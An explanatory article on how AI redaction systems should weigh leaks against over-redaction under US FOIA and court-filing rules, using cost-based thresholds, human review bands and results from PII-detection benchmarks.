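# How an AI redaction system should act when it is unsure whether to withhold

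## What a redaction system decides and the two ways it can be wrong

Redaction means removing selected parts of a document before releasing the rest. Government agencies redact records that people request, and lawyers redact papers they file in court or give to the opposing side. A redaction system is software that reads a document and decides whether to keep or remove each stretch of text, called a span.

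The system can be wrong in two ways. It can release sensitive text (a leak) or withhold text that the reader was entitled to see (an over-redaction). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

### One email from search to audit

Suppose that a journalist asks a federal housing office for its records on a boiler accident, and the search turns up this invented email:

> Maria, who lives above the boiler room, saw the valve fail on 3 March. Call 555-0142 for details. I think the draft inspection policy goes too easy on landlords, and we should not adopt it as it stands.

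The system first finds candidate spans, which are all the stretches of text that might need withholding. It releases any text it doesn't mark as a candidate. In this email, the candidates are the witness's first name, the clause about where Maria lives, the date, the phone number and the official's opinion. If the email exists only as a scan, optical character recognition must first convert it to text, and a misread digit can cause the system to miss the phone number.

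The system then gives each candidate a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the span is sensitive. The phone number is the doubtful candidate because it could be the office's public line or Maria's mobile, and nothing in the email shows which. Suppose the system scores it 0.3.

The system then compares the score with one or more thresholds and decides whether to redact the span, release it or pass it to a person. With a score of 0.3, it might well pass the span to a reviewer. The reviewer looks for the number in the office directory, does not find it, and withholds it.

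A correct decision to withhold information can still fail if the information isn't properly removed. A black rectangle over the digits doesn't protect them if a reader can copy the text underneath. Under the US rules on classified information, in the eCFR's *Subpart I—Reporting and Definitions*, a removal counts as redaction only if no "reasonably known technique or analysis" can recover the information from the copy. That definition binds only people who handle classified documents, but it is a sensible test for Maria's phone number too. The original must also be kept, since a court may later want to read it. A proposal published by Sunshine Week, an open-government campaign, would therefore have any AI system redact a fresh copy and leave the stored record unchanged.

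The office then sends the copy to the journalist. It can still release a sentence that it wrongly withheld, but it cannot take back a phone number that someone has read. An auditor later checks a sample of the released text for leaks and a sample of the withheld text for over-redactions. The auditor needs both samples because each kind of error can appear in only one of them.

A better detector would not remove all the doubt in this example. Software can recognise 555-0142 as a phone number with near certainty and still have no basis for withholding it. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) built *RedactionBench* around this gap, because a number in a public directory differs in sensitivity from the same number in a medical record. They labelled 200 documents by hand, separating text that is unsafe to share in any setting (mandatory redactions) from text whose sensitivity depends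 on context (contextual redactions), and then asked 85 people to redact a portion of the set. The participants matched the labels on 89.4% of the mandatory redactions and 94.1% of the safe text, but on only 47.7% of the contextual redactions. Any count of leaks among contextual redactions therefore depends heavily on who wrote the labels.

If the office blacks out "Maria" but leaves "who lives above the boiler room", the landlord still knows who talked. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) addresses this problem by scoring facts instead of words. It lists 8,053 propositions that a reader could infer from 514 texts, then checks separately how many sensitive ones a redaction removes and how many harmless ones it preserves. More advanced models removed more of the sensitive propositions, but preserving the harmless ones remained difficult.

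### Who is harmed, and where the law starts

The journalist's request falls under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966. It starts from disclosure. As Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, explain, federal agency records are presumptively open, subject to nine exemptions that courts read narrowly. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, adds several duties that bear directly on redaction:

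- The agency must release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record once it has deleted the exempt parts.
- Where technically feasible, it must mark each deletion at the place where it made it, with the amount of text deleted and the exemption relied on, unless the marking would itself cause harm that the exemption guards against.
- If the requester sues, the agency carries the burden of justifying what it withheld.

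Since 2016, the agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. According to the FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, the agency must therefore examine more specifically what harm releasing the material would do.

These rules apply differently to different sentences in the email. Exemption 6 is the most likely ground for withholding Maria's name and mobile number. It covers personnel, medical and similar files whose disclosure would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". If the email is in a law enforcement file, Exemption 7(C) requires the agency to show only that disclosure "could reasonably be expected" to be an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

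Whether the opinion can be withheld depends on Exemption 5, which includes the deliberative process privilege. According to Baron and colleagues, the privilege covers text that predates the decision and reflects the give and take of making it. "I think the draft inspection policy goes too easy on landlords" appears to meet both conditions. The date of the valve failure is a fact and should normally be released, though a court may excuse an agency from separating facts that are inextricably intertwined with exempt text. Baron and colleagues report that reviewers short of time often decide on whole documents at first and go paragraph by paragraph only on appeal. A reviewer who withheld this entire email would have over-redacted it.

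A leak here harms Maria, whose landlord now has a name and a number. It may also harm the office, if officials write less frankly afterwards. An over-redaction harms the journalist and the public, who cannot see what was withheld and so have little basis for challenging it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, who has litigated records requests for news outlets for over a decade, describes FOIA's core values as disclosing as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible.

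Partial release is the normal outcome. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies reviewed 824,767 requests for exempt material in the 2025 fiscal year. They released records in part for 74.82% of these requests, released them in full for 18.9%, and withheld everything for 6.28%. The two privacy exemptions, 6 and 7(C), made up 61.09% of all exemptions that agencies cited, while Exemption 5 made up 6.03%. These figures count requests and citations, so they don't show how many redactions were correct.

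Court filings, by contrast, are normally public, and the federal rules require the filer to remove a short list of identifiers. The current civil rule, reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 5.2*, lets a filer include only the last four digits of a Social Security, taxpayer or financial-account number, the year of a birth date, and the initials of a person known to be a minor. The criminal rule, set out in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 49.1. Privacy Protection For Filings Made with the Court*, also limits a home address to the city and state.

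The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would require civil and criminal filers to remove Social Security and taxpayer numbers completely and to refer to minors by pseudonyms instead of initials. Comments close on February 15, 2027, and the amendments could not take effect before December 1, 2028.

If a lawyer attached the boiler email to a civil complaint, the list would cover almost nothing in it, because it does not include phone numbers, an adult witness's first name or an official's opinion. But the list is a minimum. A judge can order further redactions for good cause, and a committee note on the site of PACER, the federal courts' public records service, gives driver's license numbers as an example of information that may need protection in a particular case. A system that redacted only the listed identifiers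 would comply with the rule but could still expose Maria.

The drafting committees concluded that even partial Social Security numbers left in a court filing help identity thieves. They also relayed a Justice Department warning that people who exploit children sometimes track federal criminal filings to find, contact and harass the victims. Redacting too much, however, keeps the public from seeing what the courts are doing.

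Lawsuits also involve a private exchange, called discovery, in which each side gives the other its relevant documents. A party most wants to withhold privileged material, such as advice from its own lawyer. A leak harms that party by revealing the advice to its opponent, while over-redaction harms the opponent, who may lose evidence without knowing it existed.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal proceeding does not waive the privilege if its holder took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. A party that used a redaction system would therefore want to be able to show what precautions it took.

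### Counting both errors

Suppose the housing office has 10,000 candidate spans, of which 200 are truly sensitive. The share of spans that are sensitive, here 2%, is called the prevalence. The table gives invented results for the system at two settings. The lenient setting withholds only spans the system rates as quite likely to be sensitive, and the strict setting withholds more.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
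|---|---|---|
| Sensitive and withheld (true positives) | 120 | 190 |
| Sensitive but released (false negatives, or leaks) | 80 | 10 |
| Harmless but withheld (false positives, or over-redactions) | 20 | 90 |
| Harmless and released (true negatives) | 9,780 | 9,710 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Recall | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 86% | 68% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
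| F2 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 decisions that were right. Both settings make 100 mistakes and so reach 99%, although one leaks 80 sensitive spans and the other leaks 10. A system that withheld nothing would leak all 200 sensitive spans and still be 98% accurate. The information retrieval textbook published by Stanford NLP also rejects accuracy for search engines, because when nearly everything belongs to one class, a program can score well by assigning everything to that class.

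Recall is the share of sensitive spans that the system withholds, which is 120 of 200 at the lenient setting. Precision is the share of withheld spans that are sensitive, which is 120 of 140 at the same setting. Each leak lowers recall, and each over-redaction lowers precision, so an evaluator needs to report both.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless spans that the system withholds. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) reports it together with recall because it reflects how useful and readable the redacted text remains. When few spans are sensitive, a low rate can still mean that many of the redactions are mistaken. At the strict setting the rate is only 0.9%, yet 90 of the 280 black bars in the release, almost a third, cover harmless text.

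Precision also changes with prevalence, even if the system stays the same, so a precision figure from one archive is a poor guide to precision in another. Baron and colleagues describe a British collection of government documents, 13.2% of which contained sensitive information. If 13.2% of the spans in the example were sensitive, the strict setting would have a precision of about 94%, up from 68%, with the same recall and false positive rate.

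The F scores combine precision and recall in one number:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system that withheld all 10,000 spans would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. Their ordinary average is 51%, but their F1 is about 4%. Baron and colleagues explain that if a classifier has an F1 of 83% and someone tunes it so that precision and recall are equal, it should find about 83% of the exempt text, and about 83% of what it flags should be exempt. The system would then release the other 17% or so of the exempt text.

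F2 sets β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. In counts, it is 5 × true positives / (5 × true positives + 4 × leaks + over-redactions), so a leak weighs four times as much in the denominator as an over-redaction. That suits FOIA reviewers, who put high recall ahead of high precision, according to Baron and colleagues. But the factor of four comes from the formula, not from the consequences for Maria or the journalist. A leak could be much more than four times as harmful as an over-redaction or, if it reveals only a mildly awkward opinion about landlords, less harmful.

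All these scores are averages over spans, but missing some spans does more harm than missing others. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test of personal-data detection, found that Presidio, a Microsoft redaction tool, had an overall F1 of 0.195 but a recall of 0.07 on the most sensitive items. A single missed identifier can also make a whole page unsafe to release, which is the premise of *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026). Its 500 scanned and rendered pages contain an average of 8.63 critical identifiers each, such as names, phone numbers and case numbers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could crop and zoom with a code tool, its F1 for locating identifiers rose from 0.090 to 0.249, but 96.8% of the pages with critical identifiers still leaked. That percentage somewhat overstates leakage, because an identifier also counted as leaked if the system covered it but gave it the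 wrong label.

Even a much better system, with a recall of 95%, would often leak something. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one leak on a page with nine critical identifiers is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a recall of about 99.4%. Real misses tend to cluster, for instance on a badly scanned page, so fewer pages leak at the same recall, but those that do leak expose more.

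## Choosing between redacting, releasing and asking from the cost of each error

The F2 score weights a leak four times as heavily as an over-redaction, whatever the text contains. A redaction system can instead decide using three estimates for each span: the probability p that the span is sensitive, the cost of a leak (C_leak) and the cost of an over-redaction (C_over). The costs need not be in money, but both must use the same unit.

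### The threshold with two actions

Suppose first that nobody is available to ask, so the system must either release the span or redact it. Releasing does harm only if the span is sensitive, so its expected cost is p × C_leak. Redacting does harm only if the span is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The system should therefore redact when

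(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_leak

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_over / (C_over + C_leak)

If a leak costs 50 and an over-redaction costs 1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The phone number in the boiler email scores 0.3, far above the threshold. Releasing it has an expected cost of 15, compared with 0.7 for redacting it.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) applies the same formula to problems such as fraud and disease, where missing a real case is far worse than a false alarm. In redaction, a threshold as low as 2% deprives readers of harmless text, because the system blacks out every span that scores just above it and about 49 in 50 of those are harmless.

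### Adding a reviewer

C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to decide, a choice now known as the reject option. In redaction, it means passing the span to a person. Suppose that this person is always right and that each review costs r. Asking then costs r whatever the value of p, and it is the best choice whenever r is lower than both of the other expected costs. That gives three rules:

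- Release the span when p is below r / C_leak.
- Redact it when p is above 1 − r / C_over.
- Ask a reviewer when p lies between these limits, in what is called the review band.

The table applies them with the same error costs as before and a review cost of 0.2. With these costs, the office would accept up to five reviews to prevent one over-redaction and up to 250 to prevent one leak.

| Probability that the span is sensitive | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of redacting | Cost of asking | Best action |
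|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Release |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 30% | 15.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 90% | 45.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Redact |

The review band runs from 0.4% to 80%. Chow's original rule gave both errors the same cost, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out that version for two classes. With a review cost of 0.2 and error costs of 1, it produces a band from 20% to 80%. Raising the cost of a leak to 50 therefore moves only the lower limit.

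In the part of the band between 0.4% and 2%, the system would release the span if it couldn't ask, so a review prevents leaks. Between 2% and 80%, it would redact the span, so a review mainly saves harmless text from redaction. Most of the band falls in this second range, even though the severe harm from a leak made the band so wide.

If reviews become more expensive, the two limits move towards each other. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the condition for a band to exist when the two errors have different costs:

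r < C_over × C_leak / (C_over + C_leak)

In the example, the right-hand side is 50/51, or about 0.98. This is the expected cost of the better automatic action at the 2% threshold, where asking helps most. If a review costs more than that, the system should never ask. The right-hand side is always smaller than the cost of either error, so when over-redaction has a very low cost, review isn't worthwhile even if a leak would be disastrous.

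Real reviewers also make mistakes, and the expected cost of those mistakes belongs in r.

Asking can substantially reduce the average cost of decisions, as a test outside redaction shows. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, used a classifier that predicts when a stretch of the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. Over 1,208 test days, a fully automatic threshold adjusted for these costs had an average cost of 0.596 a day. A version of Chow's rule that sent 31% of the days to a reviewer averaged 0.416, which is 30% less.

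The same test shows that a very low limit is hard to apply. Yu and colleagues also built a more elaborate estimator of the classifier's errors. It ranked risky days slightly better, but it sent 44% of days to review and cost 0.567 a day. With these costs, the estimator had to estimate accurately whether a risk was above or below 1%, and it was trained on only 1,195 examples. A redaction system with a limit of 0.4% would have to make even finer distinctions.

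### Why the two errors have different costs

A leak is usually the worse error because the office can't take it back, and a court may not be able to help. The US Park Police once released officers' names by mistake to the Human Rights Defense Center, which had requested records under FOIA. A district court ordered the Center not to use or share the names, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2025 that the district court had no power to issue this "clawback" order. According to Justia's *Human Rights Defense Center v. United States Park Police* (2025), the order was meant to fill a perceived gap in FOIA rather than protect a core function of the courts.

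Other courts may disagree. Blutstein (2025), in *Monthly Roundup*, notes that the Tenth Circuit upheld a clawback order in 2022. The issue also returned to the D.C. Circuit in a case between Gun Owners of America and the federal firearms agency. There, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), an advocacy group supporting the requester, argued that the Park Police ruling bars such orders. But even a valid order would come too late for Maria if her landlord had already read her number.

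An agency can reverse an over-redaction, but usually only if someone notices and contests it, so the error can be much more harmful than it looks. Suppose that hiding a sentence permanently does the public 10 units of harm, and hiding it for a year does 2. If requesters succeed in overturning one such redaction in 20 after a year, the average harm is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2, or 9.6, which is only 4% less than if no one could appeal.

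### Why one threshold doesn't suit every span

The ratio of the two costs also depends on what the span contains. The costs in this table are invented, and each review again costs 0.2.

| Type of span | Cost of a leak | Cost of an over-redaction | Threshold with two actions | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.04% to 80% |
| Victim's name | 200 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.1% to 96% |
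| Official's policy opinion | 2 | 4 | 67% | 10% to 95% |

A thief can use a leaked Social Security number for years, while a reader loses little if the system blacks out an invoice number by mistake. Leaking a victim's name can put someone in danger, but blacking out a name that turns out to be the responsible official's hides something the public needs to know, which is why the second row lists greater harm from over-redaction. An official's opinion about landlords may embarrass the office if it leaks, but it may also be what the journalist most wants to read.

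Suppose the office had no reviewers and used one threshold for everything. At 2%, it would redact an opinion with a score of 0.3 at an expected cost of 2.8, when releasing it would have an expected cost of only 0.6. At 67%, it would release a Social Security number with the same score at an expected cost of 150.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also concludes that, for software that reads invoices and bank statements, no single confidence threshold is generally best for fields whose errors have different consequences. The type of field doesn't always determine how serious an error is, because a wrong date may matter little in a search index but a great deal if it determines a filing deadline.

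The same work proves that a weighted average can hide a serious failure. For example, if Social Security numbers make up a tenth of the score, a system that handles all of them wrongly and everything else perfectly still scores 0.9, higher than a system that scores 0.8 on everything. An office therefore needs a separate limit on leaks of each critical type of information, as well as a low total cost.

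Wrongly withholding a document can cost more than leaking one. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, by Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, works through a lawsuit in which each leaked privileged document has a 2% chance of leading to a $100,000 settlement, so a leak costs $2,000 on average. But the opponent might challenge the whole review if the party withholds 4% more documents than are truly privileged. With 500 privileged documents, wrongly withholding 20 more could lead to the same settlement, at a cost of $5,000 per document. These illustrative figures would put the two-action threshold at about 71%.

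### Whether to withhold or release when in doubt

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, argue that recall matters more than precision, because failing to redact sensitive text can do much more harm than suggesting too many redactions. They tested language models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House files, looking for text covered by the deliberative process privilege. Of the setups that ran on a local computer, the one with the highest recall found 80% of the deliberative sentences, with a precision of 54%. If an agency redacted everything this setup flagged, it would black out about 870, or 27%, of the sentences not labeled deliberative.

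But Larooij and Graus write about *suggesting* redactions. If a person checks each suggestion, a false alarm takes only a few moments to review, and the public loses nothing. The argument for preferring recall is much weaker if the system redacts without a check. It is also weaker for deliberative text than for personal data, since a leaked opinion often does only mild harm. Even with checks, Baron and colleagues say that a preference for recall contributes to the delays in answering FOIA requests.

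FOIA sets the opposite default for the final decision. In the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Guidelines* (2022), the attorney general told agencies that "In case of doubt, openness should prevail" and that they may not withhold information because of speculative fears. Requesters can't enforce the guidelines in court, but the foreseeable harm test is part of the statute. Before Congress added the test, a Senate report, quoted by the American Society of Access Professionals (2024), described concerns that some agencies were overusing exemptions that allow but don't require withholding.

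Courts have since made the test more demanding. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the D.C. Circuit required agencies in a 2021 case about the deliberative process privilege to explain concretely how disclosure "would", not just "could", harm their internal discussions. The court's 2024 opinion, reproduced in Hall Approved's *Jason Leopold v. DOJ*, applies the harm test to every exemption except Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects.

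The two positions are compatible if a system flags text generously and a person withholds only what the law allows. They conflict if nobody reviews the flags or if reviewers approve them without much thought.

### Whether a cost rule can override a duty to disclose

FOIA doesn't let an agency withhold text just because releasing it could be a serious mistake. At the 2% threshold, an agency would withhold many spans that are 98% likely to be harmless, and if the requester sued, it would have to justify withholding them. It could not do so by saying that leaks are 50 times as bad as over-redactions, because that identifies neither an exemption nor a foreseeable harm. The Park Police lost partly because they gave only generic reasons for withholding the officers' names.

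Assigning a fixed error cost to a whole category of text raises a similar problem. In guidance reported by Government Executive (2023), the Justice Department tells agencies to judge foreseeable harm case by case. Courts allow some leeway when the harm is obvious. In *Rudometkin v. United States* (Department of Justice, 2025), a dispute over records about the selection of a senior military officer, the D.C. Circuit accepted rather general statements of harm because the need for confidentiality was plain. It still found that the government had not shown that it had released all the text it could reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

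An agency can use costs to decide which spans a person should check, but it needs a legal reason for each final redaction. Automatic redaction is easiest to defend when that reason is nearly the same in every case, as with a confirmed Social Security number. The law doesn't set a percentage for how sure an agency must be that a harm is foreseeable, so the agency can't decide what to do with the phone number from its score of 0.3 alone. The reviewer's failure to find the number in the office directory is a much better reason to withhold it.

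A cost rule can't override a ban on disclosure either. If a court rule requires a filer to remove most of a Social Security number, the reader's interest in seeing it doesn't matter. People named in records can sometimes challenge a planned release. In *Heritage Found. v. DOJ* (2026), as summarised by the Department of Justice, former president Joe Biden tried to stop the department from disclosing records about him. The court agreed that judges can review a decision to disclose records protected by the Privacy Act, but it found Biden unlikely to win.

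### Who may set the costs

The organisation that runs a redaction system rarely bears the harm from both kinds of error. A leak may embarrass the housing office or expose it to a lawsuit, but over-redaction mostly harms the public. If the office counted only its own losses, it would set C_over close to zero and withhold almost everything. It also can't count embarrassment as a reason to withhold, because the 2022 FOIA guidelines don't allow agencies to do so.

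*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* recommends setting such costs through a documented policy process, fixing the limits on critical errors in advance, and forbidding anyone to relax the confidence threshold after seeing the test errors. A public agency should include people in that process who can represent requesters and those named in the records. A software company's default settings are a poor substitute because the company is accountable to neither group.

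Oard and colleagues leave the estimates for the parties in a lawsuit to discuss. That at least lets one side object if the other treats wrongly withholding evidence as almost harmless.

### Deciding relevance and privilege together

A party in a lawsuit must decide whether each document is relevant and whether it is privileged. It gives the opponent the relevant documents that aren't privileged, lists the relevant privileged ones in a privilege log, and withholds the rest. *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) presents MINECORE, a method that minimises the expected cost of both decisions together.

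MINECORE works in three steps:

1. Two classifiers estimate the probability that each document is relevant and the probability that it is privileged. The software multiplies these to get the probability of each correct outcome, then chooses the outcome with the lowest expected cost.
2. Junior lawyers check relevance, starting with the documents where a check should save the most. They stop when the expected saving from the next check is no larger than its cost.
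3. The software recalculates the costs, and senior lawyers check privilege in the same way.

One of the paper's examples shows why relevance and privilege need to be considered together. A document is 90% likely to be relevant and 70% likely to be privileged, yet the software at first proposes to hand it over because the example assigns a cost of $45 to putting an irrelevant document on the privilege log. Once a junior lawyer confirms that the document is relevant, this risk disappears and the log becomes the cheapest choice, which prevents a likely leak of privileged material.

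To get realistic costs, Oard and colleagues asked three e-discovery experts to each think of a real case. In all three cases, a relevance check cost $1 and a privilege check cost $5. The table shows the main error costs, the median results, and the result of applying the review-band formula to a document already known to be relevant.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of handing over a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
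| Cost of logging a document that should go to the opponent | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Review band for privilege | 0.8% to 97% | 5% to 50% | None |
| Total cost with MINECORE | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost with no human review | $94,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost with full human review | $248,000 | $248,000 | $248,000 |

With the first expert's cost figures, full automation cost 29% more than MINECORE and full human review cost 235% more. Lawyers checked at most 9.5% of the documents for relevance and 4% for privilege. With the second expert's figures, MINECORE's advantage over full automation shrank to 2%.

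With the third expert's costs, MINECORE sent nothing to a lawyer, although a leak cost $1,000. Wrongly withholding a document cost at most $1, so it was never worth paying $1 to $5 to check. That $1 is the cost to the party withholding the document and doesn't include the harm to the opponent, who could lose evidence.

The savings in a real lawsuit could be quite different. Oard and colleagues had no suitable set of legal documents, so they used 199,328 Reuters news stories and let pairs of news topics stand in for relevance and privilege. They also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and that running the classifiers costs nothing.

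### When harmless details identify someone together

All the calculations so far give each span or document its own cost. That fails when several details are harmless separately but identify someone in combination.

Suppose the housing office manages a block with 400 tenants, and a witness statement mentions that the witness lives on the ground floor, works nights and keeps a dog. Each detail fits 40 tenants. If the details are unrelated, any two fit about four tenants, and all three fit 0.4 tenants on average. The witness fits all three, and there is a good chance that nobody else does.

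A system that judged each detail separately would give each a very low leak cost, because each fits 40 people, and release all three. Together, they would identify the witness. Adding up the three costs would still understate the harm, which comes almost entirely from the combination.

The harm from releasing a detail therefore depends on what else the reader can see. If the office withholds the night work and the dog, it can safely mention the ground floor. If it has already released those two details, mentioning the ground floor may identify the witness. It is sensible to withhold details, starting with those that matter least to the journalist, until enough tenants fit the description. How many is enough depends on who might read the release, since a landlord who knows the tenants may need only one clue.

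The system can make the usual decision about each detail, then check what a reader could infer from the whole planned release, as the *RedacBench* test does with its list of propositions. If someone is still identifiable, the system can withhold one more detail and check again. This is more practical than comparing every possible set of redactions to find the one with the lowest total cost, because a document with 20 such details has more than a million possible sets.

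That check has to include earlier releases. If the office mentioned the night work and the dog in response to a request last year, a new document that mentions only the ground floor could complete the description.

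## How well current models find sensitive text, and where their doubt comes from

The rules for weighing errors all start from p, the probability that a span is sensitive. A detector has to supply p, and the main kinds of detector differ in what they can recognise and what their scores mean.

### How detectors work and what they score

Pattern rules are the oldest kind of detector. A rule for US phone numbers might look for three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. Its basic output is yes or no, but some systems also assign a confidence value and raise it when words such as "call" or "mobile" appear nearby. Developers usually set these values by hand, so a value of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of such matches are really phone numbers. Rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they transfer badly to new settings. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) notes that British phone numbers need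 different patterns from American ones.

A token-labelling model is a small neural network that splits text into words or parts of words, called tokens, and scores each one against a list of labels, such as "start of a name" or "inside a phone number". Software then joins neighbouring tokens into spans. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released for anyone to download, labels the whole text in one pass and then searches for the most probable sequence of labels that forms coherent spans. It has 1.5 billion parameters but activates only 50 million at a time, so it can run on a laptop. Models in the related GLiNER family take category names as input along with the text, so the housing office could add "tenancy number" without retraining.

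These models produce numerical scores, but the scores usually measure whether a span belongs to a category, such as phone numbers, and not whether the office should withhold it. Privacy Filter goes part of the way, because its phone category is meant for private numbers. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, a study from the technology company Cisco, note that it passes over organisations' phone numbers that their own detector flags. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

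A large language model takes a written instruction and generates text, such as a list of identifiers or an edited copy of the document. The instruction can include the legal test, so the model can apply it to an opinion or an indirect clue that no list of categories covers. But the output often has no confidence score. Larooij and Graus, for example, had their models output only 0 or 1 for each sentence. An office can request a percentage instead, but must check those percentages against real outcomes before comparing them with a threshold.

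Working systems often combine pattern rules with token-labelling models and other classifiers, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026). In the boiler email, a rule could find the phone number and a token-labelling model could find "Maria". Finding the official's opinion and the clause about where Maria lives would probably require a language model.

### Why a detector is unsure

Sometimes the detector misses an identifier that a careful reader would spot, such as an unusual surname or an account number in an unfamiliar format. A better model, or the same model trained on better examples, usually fixes this.

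Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to determine what a string is. The boiler email doesn't show whose number 555-0142 is, so even a more capable model couldn't tell from the email. The reviewer found out by checking the office directory, and a system with access to the directory could do the same.

Sometimes informed people understand the text and still disagree about whether to withhold it. Two FOIA officers could read the official's opinion about landlords, know exactly who wrote it and when, and reach different decisions. A model can learn to imitate either officer, but someone with authority has to decide which one.

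A score of 0.3 could come from any of these causes, so the office can't tell from the score alone whether to buy a better model, connect another database or ask a lawyer.

### How well models find identifiers

Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 models on the 200 hand-labelled documents of *RedactionBench*. They scored each document with a measure called the R-Score:

R-Score = mandatory entities covered / (all mandatory entities + penalties for partly redacted contextual entities + penalties for over-redaction)

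An entity is one piece of information, such as a full name, and redacting half of it earns half a point. Redacting harmless text adds 1 to the score's denominator, or 2 if the redaction covers everything between one entity and the next. An entity is contextual if its sensitivity depends on the situation. There is normally no penalty for redacting a contextual entity completely or leaving it alone, but redacting half of it adds 0.5 to the denominator.

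Suppose a document has ten mandatory entities. A model covers eight of them and half of a ninth, misses the tenth, and blacks out two harmless words in separate places. Its score is 8.5 / (10 + 2), or about 0.71. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best mean score in the test, also about 0.71.

The R-Score treats leaks and over-redactions almost equally. On this document, one missed entity would lower a perfect score to 0.90, and one over-redaction would lower it to 0.91. A mean of 0.71 therefore doesn't show how much a model leaked. It also doesn't show whether the model handled contextual entities sensibly, because redacting all of them usually earns the same score as redacting none.

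The table gives mean scores for two large language models, Privacy Filter and the best GLiNER model. Logs are automatic records of computer activity.

| Model | All 200 documents | Government | Legal | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Gretel GLiNER | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

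The best model overall was not the best on government or legal documents, and on legal documents the much smaller Privacy Filter nearly matched GPT-5.4. Each category has only 16 to 18 documents, so small differences between models mean little. Still, an agency would learn more by testing models on its own kind of records than from the overall ranking. The means also hide bad results on individual documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.45 or less on a fifth of the documents.

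GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 on 48 documents that people had also redacted. The people scored 0.77 when Brynjólfsson and colleagues combined their redactions by taking the most common choice for each character. The human redactors lost points mainly by redacting too much and marking spans imprecisely. They were members of the public with a university degree, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can match a trained FOIA reviewer.

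These results date from June 2026 and don't include the newest models. By October, Hsu and Berlin were using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol to check their labels. Newer models would probably cover more mandatory entities, but the R-Score couldn't show whether they are better at contextual decisions.

### Names and languages that models miss more often

Identifiers with a regular format are easier to find. Uppala (2026) compared several detectors in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* and found that email addresses were the easiest to detect, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, postal addresses and finally people's names.

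Some names are much harder to recognise than others. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into five short passages that could describe either a person or a thing. One example is "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", where Adomite is a real surname one letter away from the mineral adamite.

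They then asked 12 language models to find the names. Eleven of the 12 models found at least 96% of 200 popular American first names. The models found between 59% and 87% of the unusual names. GPT-5 found 97% of the popular names, 72% of the unusual ones and 12% of those that resemble minerals.

The models also treated the same name differently in different passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this for at least 10% of the names in every unusual group. A redaction system can reduce the resulting leaks with little extra computation by searching the whole document for any name it has found once.

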